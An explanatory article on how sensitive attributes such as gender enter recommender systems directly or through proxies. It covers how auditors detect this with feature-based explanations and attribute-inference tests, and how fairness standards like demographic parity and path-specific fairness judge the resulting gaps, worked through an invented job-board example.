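# Sensitive user attributes in recommender systems: tracing their influence with feature-based explanations and adjusting for it

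## Recommenders, personal attributes and explanations: the basics

A recommender system is software that searches a collection too large for anyone to look through and picks the few items a person is most likely to want. Shops use recommenders for products, streaming services for films and songs, and employment sites for vacancies. The software needs information about people, and some of it concerns attributes such as gender, age and ethnicity. Treating people differently because of these attributes is often wrong and sometimes illegal. It is hard to tell from outside whether and how this information has changed a person's recommendations. Much of the research on that question relies on explanations that trace a recommendation back to features of the user.

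### How a recommender scores and ranks

Most recommenders start from three kinds of data, which *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists as users, items and interactions. An interaction can be explicit, such as a star rating, or implicit, such as a click or a long stay on a page. User data may be only an identifier, or it may be a registration profile with age, gender, income and location.

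The interactions form a table with one row per user and one column per item. Nearly every cell is empty because each person has tried few of the items. The recommender estimates the missing values.

Collaborative filtering recommends items based on the behaviour of other users. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of a viewer called Joe who likes three films. The system finds three other people who liked the same films. All three also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so it recommends that first, followed by *Dune*, which two of them liked. This procedure doesn't require knowing who Joe is. Content filtering, the older alternative, matches item descriptions to a user profile, which may explicitly include demographic facts.

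Matrix factorization, the version of collaborative filtering that Koren and colleagues favour, gives every user and every item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them. Such a list is an embedding. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. With only two positions, a user at (0.9, −0.4) and an item at (0.5, 0.2) give 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37. The numbers come from training. The procedure predicts a rating that it already has, compares the prediction with the real one, shifts both lists slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next rating. In symbols, it looks for the user lists p and item lists q that minimise

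Σ (r − p·q)² + λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²),

where r is a known rating and the term with λ penalises large numbers, so that the model does not simply memorise the table.

Nobody assigns meanings to the positions in an embedding, but some positions can be interpreted afterward. When Koren and colleagues factorized the ratings of Netflix users, the first position had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end, and dramas and serious comedies with strong female leads at the other. The factorization had produced something close to a gender axis from film ratings, although this is the researchers' own reading of where the films fell, and they did not check it against the viewers' gender.

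Once every item has a score, the system sorts the items by score and shows the K highest, called the top-K list. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restates this using a threshold for each user, the lowest score that still makes the list. An item appears exactly when its score reaches the threshold.

To judge the list, a tester hides some of each user's past interactions, has the system rank the catalogue, and checks where the hidden items appear. The usual measure is nDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain). *Correct and Weight* (2026) gives the standard formula. A hidden item at position n within the top K scores 1/log₂(1 + n), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The tester adds up these scores and divides by the sum for a perfect ordering. Suppose a user has two hidden items and a list of three puts them first and third. They score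 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, a perfect list would score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and nDCG@3 is 0.92. If they came second and third, it would be 0.69.

nDCG@K ignores whatever happens below position K, and this matters because large systems seldom rank the whole catalogue in one go. For a decade the industrial pattern has been a cascade of retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking, as *TGR* (2026) describes it, with each stage passing a shorter list to the next. Newer generative recommenders, which produce a code for the next item much as a language model produces a word, can take over one stage or all of them. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) documents a single model that replaced an entire cascade at Yandex Music, including more than 15 separate candidate generators, and raised the number of active users by 1.41%. The commoner use is retrieval alone, according to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers,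 Worse Retrievers*. They measured what reinforcement learning does to such models. On one set of Amazon reviews nDCG@10 rose from 11.59% to 12.55%, while the share of users whose next item was anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. An item lost at retrieval never gets a score from the later stages, so an auditor who examines only the final ranking can miss the place where a difference between users arose.

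### Sensitive attributes and their stand-ins

A fact about a user, such as gender, age or ethnicity, is a sensitive attribute if most people think unequal treatment based on it is wrong or if the law restricts such treatment. Formal work usually represents it as a label. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) describes a user by a vector of features, a protected characteristic G that equals 0 or 1, and a record of which items turned out to be relevant. Keeping G separate from the other features lets a researcher compare the two groups whether or not the recommender uses G.

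Discrimination law and data protection law cover different sets of attributes. Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2016) prohibits discrimination on any ground "such as" sex, race, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, among others. *What is special category data?*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, along with genetic and some biometric data, but not sex or age. A job board that stores its users' gender may therefore hold no special category data and still discriminate. Under the same guidance, a platform that infers somebody's religion to target advertisements is processing special category data, however uncertain the inference.

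Researchers use the term "sensitive attribute" more loosely than the law does, and tend to work with whatever columns their datasets have. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), the sensitive attributes are gender, age and occupation for a film dataset, but academic degree, years of experience and field of study for a job dataset. Most employers would call those last three qualifications, so results on "sensitive attributes" in this literature do not always concern legally protected characteristics.

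A proxy is a feature that is not itself sensitive but correlates with a sensitive attribute, so a model can use it in the attribute's place. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives the example of a search for "books for teenagers", which implies an age range. The age may be the searcher's or that of a niece they are buying a gift for, so a proxy can also be misleading about the user.

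A sensitive attribute can influence recommendations directly, as an input to the model, or indirectly, through proxies or past behaviour. Both routes appear in an extended score that Koren and colleagues propose for users with very few ratings. It represents the user as a sum of embeddings: one learned for that individual, one built from the items they have looked at or bought, and one for each known attribute, such as gender, age group or postcode. Gender enters directly through its own embedding, and can enter indirectly through the individual and item-based ones wherever men and women differ in what they click on. Deleting the gender embedding removes only the direct influence. In *Selective Post-hoc Bias Mitigation via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, Shithy, Stratigi and Stefanidis reject simple removal of the feature as a guarantee of fairness because correlated features may still encode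 it.

### A job board with a gap

An invented job board illustrates these ideas. Half its users are women, and it has one well-paid engineering job to advertise. It scores users with a simple rule in which everyone starts at 0.50 and three facts change the score.

| Feature | Effect on score | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a woman | −0.10 | 0% | 100% |
| Has had a career break | −0.20 | 10% | 40% |
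| Has searched for engineering jobs | +0.30 | 50% | 30% |

The board shows the job to every user who scores 0.46 or more. Within each gender, career breaks and engineering searches are independent.

Given these shares, the mean score for men is 0.50 − 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.50 − 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.63. For women, it is 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.41. The difference is 0.22.

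A difference of this kind is a group gap: the difference between two groups of users in an average outcome, such as a score, the chance of seeing an item, or recommendation quality measured by nDCG. Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. It is one of several competing definitions of fairness, and a gap is not always objectionable. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* that younger listeners generally like hip-hop more than older ones do, so a music service that plays them more of it may simply be matching their tastes, though the survey adds that some of them sometimes want music less typical of their age group. The survey also cites research in which the promotion of high-paying jobs varied by gender. That gap is troubling because the stakes are high and gender is a poor reason for withholding a vacancy.

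Some of the three effects on the job board are easier to defend than others. Few people would object to showing engineering jobs to users who search for them, though one might ask why fewer women search. The 0.10 that women lose for being women has no such justification. Reasonable people will disagree about the career break, since an employer may care about recent practice, but women on this board are four times as likely as men to have had one. People need to know that these are the three effects before they can debate them.

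### Why the scores do not reveal the cause

An auditor who has only the scores cannot tell how the rule uses gender. The board could have ignored gender, starting at 0.42, subtracting 0.40 for a career break and adding 0.50 for an engineering search. Men would then average 0.42 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.63, and women 0.42 − 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.41. Or it could have used only gender, giving each man 0.63 and each woman 0.41. Both alternatives produce the same means as the actual rule, and so the same gap of 0.22. Removing gender from the rule would leave the gap unchanged under the first alternative and eliminate it under the second.

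Individual scores are no more informative by themselves. Under the board's actual rule, a man with no career break who has never searched for engineering jobs scores 0.50, and so does a woman who has had a break and has searched for them. To separate the possible causes, the auditor needs the inputs as well as the scores, some account of how the inputs produce the scores, and the frequency of each input in each group.

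In a real recommender, it is hard to tell which features produced a result. The scoring rule may be a product of embeddings, and Zhang and Chen (2020) write in *Explainable Recommendation* that the factors in them "do not possess intuitive meanings". Ge and colleagues add that recommenders use so many explicit and implicit features that the ones behind an unfair result may not be the obvious candidates, such as gender, race or age.

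### Two kinds of feature-based explanation

The term "feature-based explanation" has an established meaning in recommender research. *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025), a survey of how recommenders present their reasons, uses it for explanations that tell users which features of an item should appeal to them, for instance with film tags or a word cloud. These are of little use to an auditor, who needs to know which input features are responsible for a model's output or for a gap between groups.

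One way to give such an account is to divide the credit among the features. On the job board, a woman who has had a career break and has never searched for engineering jobs scores 0.20, which is 0.30 below the starting value. The break accounts for 0.20 of that loss and her gender for 0.10. The division is easy here because the scoring rule only adds and subtracts. Where features interact, the standard tool is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a total among contributors by averaging what each adds over all the orders in which they could join. If one worker alone produces 2, another alone produces 4, and the pair produces 10, the first adds 2 when she joins first and 6 when she joins second, so her share is 4 and her colleague's is 6. The widely used method SHAP applies this rule to the features of a model, and *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability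 in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists it among the techniques that work on a recommender of any design. The same principle can show how much each feature contributes to a gap between groups.

The other way to explain a recommendation is with a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the result. For the same woman, removing the career break gives a score of 0.40, still under the threshold of 0.46. Treating her as a man gives 0.30. Adding one engineering search gives 0.50, and the job appears. Both explanations are correct, even though the career break has the largest share of the blame and removing it would not have made the job appear. An auditor can test for direct influence with the flip test, which changes only the sensitive attribute and checks whether the recommendation changes.

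Either kind may describe the model badly. Some models, like the job board's rule, are simple enough to read. For others, a separate procedure produces the explanation afterwards, and Ge and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how the model works inside. The risk is greatest when the explanation is fluent prose. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of training a text generator on customer reviews, because a review records a customer's opinion, which may be quite different from the system's reasons. They generate the text from SHAP values instead.

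*Polarization by Default* (2026) studies language models that choose which content to recommend. The sensitive attributes belong to the people who wrote the content, not to its readers. For each of 54 experimental conditions, the researchers trained a random forest, a model made of many small decision trees, to predict the language model's choices, and then computed SHAP values for the forest. The demographic features scored below 0.03, compared with more than 0.10 for how polarizing the content was, yet the recommendations still showed measurable demographic bias. The researchers conclude that the bias was indirect and came through the content, so masking the demographic features would not remove it. That is plausible, but the SHAP values describe the forests and may not accurately reflect what influenced the language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the forests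 averaged 0.746 at predicting the choices, and the worst scored 0.571.

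## Finding the ways an attribute gets into the model

The job board's rule has a line for gender, but a trained recommender has only thousands or millions of learned numbers. An auditor can start from the list of inputs to find the direct routes by which an attribute enters the model, but needs experiments to find the indirect ones.

### The attribute as an input

The simplest way for an attribute to get into the model is as a column in the training data. The input for each prediction is a row of numbers, with a column for every user, every item and every value of each attribute. To score a film for a particular woman, the system puts a 1 in her column, the film's column and the column for "woman", and a 0 everywhere else. This is called one-hot encoding.

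Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, introduced a model that works directly on such rows. Apache SystemDS's *Algorithms Reference Factorization Machines*, part of the documentation of a machine-learning system, gives the score as

ŷ(x) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ.

Here w₀ is a starting value, wᵢ is a weight for column i, and vᵢ is that column's embedding of k numbers. So gender gets an embedding, just as each user and film does. The angle brackets mean the same product of two embeddings as in matrix factorization.

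Since almost every x is 0, few terms survive. For user u, item i and gender g, the score is

w₀ + w_u + w_i + w_g + ⟨v_u, v_i⟩ + ⟨v_g, v_i⟩ + ⟨v_u, v_g⟩.

When the system ranks items for one person, terms that don't depend on the item i cannot change the order. The remaining terms are w_i + ⟨v_u + v_g, v_i⟩. The gender embedding v_g shifts every woman's own embedding v_u by the same amount, and the effect on each item depends on that item's embedding v_i.

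Suppose the job board switched to a model of this kind, with a column for women and none for men. Suppose the engineering job is at (0.5, 0.2), a teaching job is at (−0.3, 0.4) and the column for women is at (−0.2, 0). Being a woman then changes the engineering score by −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10 and the teaching score by −0.2 × −0.3 = +0.06. The engineering change equals the board's old deduction. An auditor who checked only the weight w_g might find zero and miss both effects. That weight matters only if the system compares scores between people or against a fixed cut-off, as the board does.

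Factorization also gives the model a gender adjustment for every film, including films that no woman has rated. A film dataset with 845 users, 1,574 films and two genders has 2,421 columns and about 2.9 million pairs of columns, too many to estimate a separate weight for each pair reliably. Factorization instead learns 50 numbers per column, about 121,000 in total.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a recommender in which one neural network picked candidate videos and a second ranked them. The system took the user's region and device as embeddings, and gender and age as numbers scaled to between 0 and 1. YouTube included demographic features to give new users reasonable recommendations. Such a network has no gender embedding for an auditor to inspect. Its layers mix the gender number with the other inputs, so being a woman may raise a video's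 score for one viewer and lower it for another with a different history. The design is ten years old, so it doesn't show what YouTube does now.

Recommender systems usually collect these facts to serve new users. *A Scalable Recommendation Engine for New Users and Items* (2022) combines collaborative filtering with information such as age, gender and browsing history to start making recommendations, on the assumption that similar people like similar things.

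Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023) question even this in *Much Ado About Gender*, a review of how research on search and recommendation uses gender. New users can click only on what the system shows them. If it shows women romances because they are women, some will click, and those clicks become evidence in the next round of training that women like romances, even though the same people might have clicked on any comparable film. Pinney and colleagues present this as a risk that needs study and do not measure it. If it does happen, deleting the gender column later would not remove its influence from the click data.

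A system can also guess the attribute and use the guess as an input. Pinney and colleagues describe a tool that KFC and the Chinese technology company Baidu installed in 300 Beijing restaurants. It estimated a customer's age, gender and "beauty" from their face and suggested a meal. In Baidu's example, it recommended a chicken burger, wings and a Coke to a man in his early twenties, and porridge and soybean milk to a woman in her fifties. An auditor who checked only what customers had declared about themselves would have missed these guesses.

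### What behaviour gives away

Even if the designers never collect gender, the model trains on behaviour that differs between men and women. On the job board, four out of five users with a career break are women.

Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, measured how strongly film preferences are linked to gender. They asked 630 people how much they liked each of 21 genres. With the other genres held constant, respondents who strongly liked action films had 5.4 times the odds of being men compared with those who did not like them at all. The figure for war films was 4.9. A strong liking for family films multiplied the odds of being a woman by 6.7, though the plausible range is 1.3 to 33. Most respondents were students or teachers recruited through links on social media or in emails.

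They then trained classifiers to predict gender from the ratings in two public datasets, MovieLens 1M (6,040 users) and Yahoo!Movie (7,637 users). They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing gives 0.5. From ratings alone, the best classifiers reached 0.86 on MovieLens and 0.81 on Yahoo!Movie. Adding counts of how many "male" and "female" genres each person had watched raised these to only 0.87 and 0.84, presumably because the ratings already held most of that information.

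Roy and colleagues also report that 74.5% of MovieLens users have tastes that fit the stereotype for their gender, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Because 71.7% of the users are men, the figure would be 71.7% even if every user, male or female, leaned toward the "male" genres. The AUC is much better evidence because the imbalance does not inflate it in this way.

A collaborative filter trains on this sort of data, but its embeddings may not keep the information. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers through a small set of units, on a shopping recommender. A language model then labelled each of 50 units by looking at the products that activated it most. Six responded consistently to categories such as women's clothing, lingerie and dresses, and the researchers call this a "gender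 sensitive axis". But they picked the six by product category, so a man buying presents for his wife would presumably activate them too, and a woman who buys only garden tools would not. The units show that the recommender tracks interest in women's fashion. That is a plausible proxy for gender, but finding out how good a proxy it is would require comparing the units' activations with the shoppers' actual gender.

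### Text as a source

Recommenders increasingly take in text as well, which a language model turns into embeddings. Some of this text is about the user, such as reviews, search queries and comments. Pinney and colleagues mention one system that predicts gender from the news pages people visit and the comments they write. Where a language model makes the recommendations itself, the user or the designer may write the attribute directly into the prompt, and its influence is then easy to test by swapping the words.

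Text about items is less obviously personal. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) asked whether someone who obtained only the embeddings of item descriptions could identify the items. The attacker runs a list of film titles, or descriptions written by a language model, through the same embedding model. For each stolen embedding, the attacker ranks these candidates by how closely their embeddings match its direction. The score is the average of 1/rank for the correct item, so 1 means the correct item always ranks first and 0.5 means it ranks roughly second.

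With 1,000 films and embeddings made only from plot summaries, an attacker who had only the titles scored between 0.78 and 0.92 across six embedding models. For books, the score was between 0.45 and 0.69. Beková and Alves then had a language model rewrite the film plots without titles, actors or other identifying names. This cut the title-only attacker's score to between 0.06 and 0.17, but an attacker with descriptions still scored between 0.32 and 0.51, and the rewritten text made rating predictions worse. They also showed that an attacker who knows a few of a person's ratings can often pick that person out of the dataset and so recover their whole history.

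This experiment did not involve inferring gender or age, but it is relevant to the idea that a history stored as embeddings is anonymous or neutral. If an embedding identifies the film, a list of embeddings is as informative as a list of films, and Roy and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 from film ratings.

### Training with and without the attribute

Once the auditor has a list of possible routes, the most direct way to check an input is to train the system once with the column and once without it, then compare the outputs. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) did this in *Gender In Gender Out*. They chose factorization machines because adding a column changes nothing else about the model's design, and they added one attribute at a time to keep the effects separate.

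The experiments used three public datasets. After users with fewer than 20 interactions were removed, MovieLens 100K had 845 users and 1,574 films, MovieLens 1M had 5,755 users and 3,624 films, and a subset of data from the music service LastFM had 836 listeners and about 12,000 artists. Ratings of 3 or more counted as positive interactions. The most recent 10% of interactions were used for testing, another 10% for tuning and the rest for training. The system gave each user a list of 50 items. The results for the two film datasets follow.

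| Attribute added | nDCG, 100K | Films recommended, 100K | nDCG, 1M | Films recommended, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0888 | 970 | 0.0743 | 1,988 |
| Gender | 0.1042 | 825 | 0.0731 | 1,703 |
| Age | 0.1002 | 867 | 0.0718 | 1,583 |
| Occupation | 0.0980 | 1,008 | 0.0715 | 1,606 |
| US state | 0.1015 | 1,009 | 0.0768 | 2,002 |

"Films recommended" is the number of different films that appeared in any user's list. On the smaller dataset, every attribute improved accuracy, and gender improved it most, by 17%. On the larger one, gender, age and occupation all made it slightly worse. The larger dataset has about 145 interactions per user, compared with 96 in the smaller one, so perhaps the interactions already contained whatever information gender could have added, though this is a guess. The published table gives no spread across repeated training runs, and a difference of 0.0012 could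 easily be noise.

The effect on variety is more consistent. Adding gender cut the number of different films recommended by 15% on the smaller dataset and 14% on the larger. On LastFM it cut the number of different artists by 14%, from 4,508 to 3,866, while nDCG rose a little, from 0.1985 to 0.2082. The reason may be that the formula moves every woman's embedding in the same direction, so women's lists may converge on the same items, and likewise for men. US state, which splits users into 52 small groups, did not reduce variety on either film dataset. Occupation, with 21 groups, reduced it on one and raised it on the other, so the number of groups cannot be the full explanation.

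The gender row for MovieLens 1M is the most important one for an auditor. Accuracy barely changed, so anyone who looked only at nDCG would have concluded that the gender column hardly mattered, but 285 films had dropped out of everyone's recommendations. An average over all users also doesn't show whether women or men gained or lost from the change.

### Guessing the attribute from what comes out

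The with-and-without comparison misses anything the model learns about gender from behaviour, because both versions learn it. To detect this, the auditor runs a second check, which trains a classifier on users whose gender is known to predict it from the model's embeddings of them or from their recommendation lists.

The job board's rule displays the engineering job to 95% of men and 30% of women. Someone who guesses "man" for everyone who saw the job and "woman" for everyone else is right 82.5% of the time. The gender-blind rule with the same average scores, which starts at 0.42, displays the job only to people who have searched for engineering, a group that includes 50% of men and 30% of women. The same guess is then right 60% of the time, which is less accurate but still better than chance.

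The best possible guess of a user's gender, made directly from their career breaks and searches, is right 65% of the time. A rule that sees only those two features cannot reveal more about gender than they do, so the board's rule must get gender from somewhere else to reach 82.5%. In practice, the auditor never has the best possible classifier, so a comparison like this gives evidence of direct influence but not proof.

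Slokom and colleagues ran the check on their lists of 50 and measured the results with macro F1. For each gender, F1 combines the share of guesses of that gender that were right with the share of people of that gender whom the classifier found. Macro F1 averages the scores for the two genders. The baseline was a classifier that always picks the larger group. On MovieLens 100K, the baseline scored 0.420, while the classifier scored 0.486 on lists made without any user attributes and 0.535 on lists made with gender in the training data. On MovieLens 1M, the corresponding scores were 0.419, 0.496 and 0.502. They conclude that the lists contain a weak but consistent signal, even when the recommender was trained without the attribute.

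For gender, even "weak" may be an overstatement. The baseline that always guesses "man" scores only 0.42 because it scores zero on the women. Guessing at random, with men in the right proportion, would score about 0.50 without using the lists. Three of the four figures are about that or lower. Only 0.535 is clearly higher, and it comes from a dataset of 845 people where results varied by up to 0.033 between test splits. The MovieLens ratings are also more than twenty years old. The experiment mostly establishes the method, which usefully requires only the lists.

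Two papers from 2026 use stronger methods to extract the attribute, and their main results need the same caution. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Hayder, 2026) builds a recommender on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as "user 7, watched, film 12". A second, smaller model then predicts each user's gender from their recommendations. With ten recommendations per user, it was correct for 71% of users on both Yahoo!Movie and MovieLens 100K. With five, it was correct for 70% on Yahoo!Movie and 63% on MovieLens 100K.

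Hayder compares these figures with a coin toss, but about 71% of Yahoo!Movie users are men, by the counts in Roy and colleagues, so always answering "man" would be as accurate. A better comparison is Hayder's test with random films in place of the recommendations, which lowered the accuracy on Yahoo!Movie to 51% or 52%. The attacking model was evidently not just answering "man", and the real lists contained information about gender.

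Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, varied how much information was available for guessing a user's gender. Every attempt started from lists of 20 recommendations and the genders of some other users. On MovieLens 1M, a neural network with only this information was right for 68% to 71% of users, again no better than always answering "man". It reached 74% when it also had the recommender's item embeddings. Zhang and Liu's own method builds a copy of the recommender, uses item titles to extend each list to 50 items, and learns which positions in the list matter most. It reached 76.4% when it also had the viewing records and genders of 90% of the other users.

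The F1 scores are more informative. The neural network scored 0.64 with the lists alone, and the best version of the full method scored 0.67. If these are averages over the two genders, as in Slokom and colleagues, both are well above the 0.50 expected from random guessing, so most of the signal was already in the lists. Age and occupation were harder to predict, with at most 47% accuracy across seven age bands and 21% across 21 occupation categories. On LastFM, with 844 listeners, the best accuracy for gender was 65%.

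Zhang and Liu also attacked a recommender whose designers had trained it to hide gender. The simple network's accuracy at predicting gender from lists alone dropped from 71% to 57%, but the full method's dropped only from 76% to 74%. An auditor who tried only the simple network would have greatly overestimated the protection. Accurate predictions show that an attribute is recoverable, but inaccurate ones may only mean that the classifier is poor.

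### What the gender labels leave out

All these checks need labels, which are cruder than the attributes they represent. Pinney and colleagues examined 598 papers from leading search and recommendation venues between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 73 used a gender variable, and 62 of those treated gender as strictly male or female without comment. The other 11 acknowledged the limitation or added a category such as "unisex". None had categories that affirmed non-binary people. The labels came from people's own declarations in 53 papers, from annotators in 16 and from inference in 7, with some papers using more than one method. Even a declared label can be wrong if the form offered only two options.

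How a model encodes gender also affects how it can represent a third group. One-hot encoding can give that group its own column and embedding, although the model would have to learn the embedding from few users. A single number between 0 and 1, as in YouTube's 2016 design, places the group between men and women before training starts.

Pinney and colleagues advise against personalizing by gender and against predicting it, because predictions rely on stereotypes and will most likely misrepresent transgender and gender non-conforming people. They view audits more favourably, partly because auditors usually publish totals rather than a guess about each person. The classifier check is hard to place because it is an audit, but the auditor has to predict individuals' gender to find out whether the system reveals it. It also measures only how well the system separates users labelled as men from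 those labelled as women. In MovieLens, where those are the only two labels, it cannot detect what happens to users who are neither.

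## Measuring the difference and deciding whether it is unfair

If a classifier can guess users' gender from their recommendations, the lists carry information about gender, but that doesn't show that anyone is worse off. To find out whether anyone is, an auditor has to choose an outcome, compare it between the groups, and decide which differences are acceptable. Researchers have several exact standards for this, and the job board passes some and fails others.

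### Equal outcomes

A user sees the board's engineering job if they score 0.46 or more. The only men who miss it are those with a career break and no engineering search, who score 0.30. They make up 10% × 50% = 5% of men, so 95% of men see the job. Only the 30% of women who have searched for engineering see it. They score 0.70, or 0.50 after a career break, while the other women score at most 0.40.

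Demographic parity requires

E[Y | man] = E[Y | woman],

where Y is the outcome and E[Y | man] is its average among men. If Y is the score, the gap is 0.22. If Y is 1 for people who see the job and 0 for everyone else, the gap is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, or 65 percentage points. The cut-off enlarges the difference because 42% of women score exactly 0.40, just below it. Users never learn their scores, so the display gap is the one that matters to them.

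An outsider can often do this calculation, because it needs only the outcomes and the group labels. But it ignores the reasons for a gap. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate because they tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. Admitting more women until the rates matched might have been unfair to male applicants.

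### Equal quality

The auditor can instead require recommendations to be equally good for both groups:

E[nDCG | man] = E[nDCG | woman].

Suppose the interactions hidden for the nDCG test on the job board are applications for engineering jobs, and only people who had searched for engineering applied. With a single job to show, an applicant's nDCG is 1 if they see it and 0 if they don't. Every applicant sees it, so the average nDCG is 1 for both sexes and the gap is zero.

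The board passes this test even though it shows the job to 90% of the men who never searched and none of the women who never searched. The calculation leaves these people out because they have no applications to hold out for testing. It also leaves out any woman who would have applied if she had known about the vacancy. Equal quality makes more sense for a music service, where the main question is whether the service works equally well for each group, and where giving the groups equal exposure to each song would help nobody.

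### The same result had the attribute been different

Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals. A recommender meets this standard if each user would have had the same result with a different sensitive attribute, allowing for everything that would have followed from the difference. In symbols,

P(R_{S←s} = r | x, s) = P(R_{S←s′} = r | x, s)

for every result r and every alternative value s′. Here s is the user's actual attribute, x is everything else the auditor knows about them, and S←s′ stands for a world in which the attribute had been s′ from the start.

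The flip test changes only the recorded gender, so a woman's career break and searches stay the same. Counterfactual fairness allows for the possibility that she would not have taken the break if she were a man. To test for it, the auditor therefore needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what gender influences.

Suppose that gender causes the differences in breaks and searches between men and women on the board, that being a woman only ever adds breaks and prevents searches, and that the two effects are independent. Take a woman with a career break and no engineering search, who scores 0.20. Among women 40% have had a break, against 10% of men, so the chance that she would have had one as a man is 10/40, or 1/4. Among women 30% have searched, against 50% of men, so 20 of every 70 women who have not searched would have done so as men, and her chance of having searched is 2/7. As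 a man, she would still miss the job only if she had the break and no search, which has a probability of 1/4 × 5/7, or about 18%. She would therefore have had about an 82% chance of seeing it.

Repeating this for all women gives 95%, the same as the men's rate, so the average effect of gender equals the demographic gap of 65 points. The two standards still differ. Suppose the board showed the job to every man who had searched for engineering and to a random half of women. If 50% of each group saw it, demographic parity would be satisfied. But a woman who had searched for engineering would have only a 50% chance of seeing the job, while she would have been certain to see it if she were a man.

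Under these assumptions, a counterfactually fair board would also satisfy demographic parity, so counterfactual fairness is the stricter standard. It is also harder to verify because nobody can observe the same person as a woman and as a man, so no dataset can confirm the assumption used to get 1/4 from 10% and 40%.

### Accepting some routes and rejecting others

Counterfactual fairness rules out every difference that follows from the attribute, including differences in taste. Zhu and colleagues object that this goes too far because some influence of the attribute is legitimate. For example, race can shape the culture somebody grows up in, and so the tableware they use, and few people would find it offensive if an online shop recommended chopsticks to East Asian customers. A recommender that blocks all of the attribute's influence will serve people worse.

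Path-specific fairness requires the auditor to list the routes from the attribute to the result and to judge each one. Zhu and colleagues define the bias as

PSBias = E[R with s′ on the unfair routes and s on the fair ones | x, s] − E[R with s on every route | x, s].

Here x covers only features that the attribute does not influence. For a woman on the job board, s is "woman" and s′ is "man". The auditor imagines her as a man along the unfair paths and as a woman along the others. The bias is the resulting change in her chance of seeing the job, and path-specific fairness requires this change to be zero.

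Gender affects the job board's recommendations directly, lowering women's scores by 0.10, and indirectly through career breaks and engineering searches. Even under the same causal assumptions, the results depend on which of these three effects the auditor considers unfair.

| Routes judged unfair | Women's mean score without them | Women who would see the job | Unfair part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
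| Gender itself | 0.51 | 72% | 42 points |
| Gender and career breaks | 0.57 | 93% | 63 points |
| Gender and searches | 0.57 | 80% | 50 points |
| All of them | 0.63 | 95% | 65 points |

If engineering searches count as a free preference and the other routes are unfair, 63 of the 65 points are unfair. If searches reflect past discouragement, all 65 are. The dispute over searches therefore changes the unfair part by only 2 points, even though searches account for 0.06 of the 0.22 difference in scores. This is because of the cut-off. Without the deduction for being a woman, anyone with no career break scores at least 0.50 and sees the job, whether or not they have searched for engineering.

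Whether searches count as a free preference matters much more under the gender-blind rule with the same average scores. That rule shows the job only to people who have searched, so its entire 20-point gap runs through searches. The path-specific bias is zero if searches reflect a free preference and 20 points if they result from discouragement. An auditor should do this calculation before arguing about women's preferences, because the answer may change the measured bias by only 2 points or by the entire gap.

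The effect of a route also depends on what else the auditor has changed. If women on the original board searched as often as men but kept the deduction and the career breaks, 50% of them would see the job, a rise of 20 points. Once the auditor had removed the other routes, searching as often as men made a difference of 2 points.

### Is a search a free choice?

The argument for treating searches as preferences is that users typed them. A job board that ignored them would be of little use, and respecting people's choices includes respecting choices that are more common in one group. The same applies to tastes linked to age or culture, such as younger listeners' liking for hip-hop.

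This argument is strongest when the system uses the person's own behaviour. A seventeen-year-old who plays hip-hop every day has given the service a reason to recommend more of it. His age alone is a much weaker reason, since plenty of seventeen-year-olds dislike hip-hop. Zhu and colleagues likewise accept that some users behave as a stereotype would predict, but write that a recommender should not extend that behaviour to other users with the same attribute. Their own chopsticks example fits poorly with this principle. It is reasonable to show chopsticks to a customer who has bought rice bowls, but a customer who sees them only because of an East Asian surname may well find the suggestion irritating.

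However, people search for what they think is open to them. A woman who expects engineering firms to turn her down may never look for jobs there, so her not searching reflects her expectations. Earlier recommendations can also limit what people search for, through the feedback loop between exposure and clicks that Pinney and colleagues describe. Zhu and colleagues count this among the unfair influences on behaviour.

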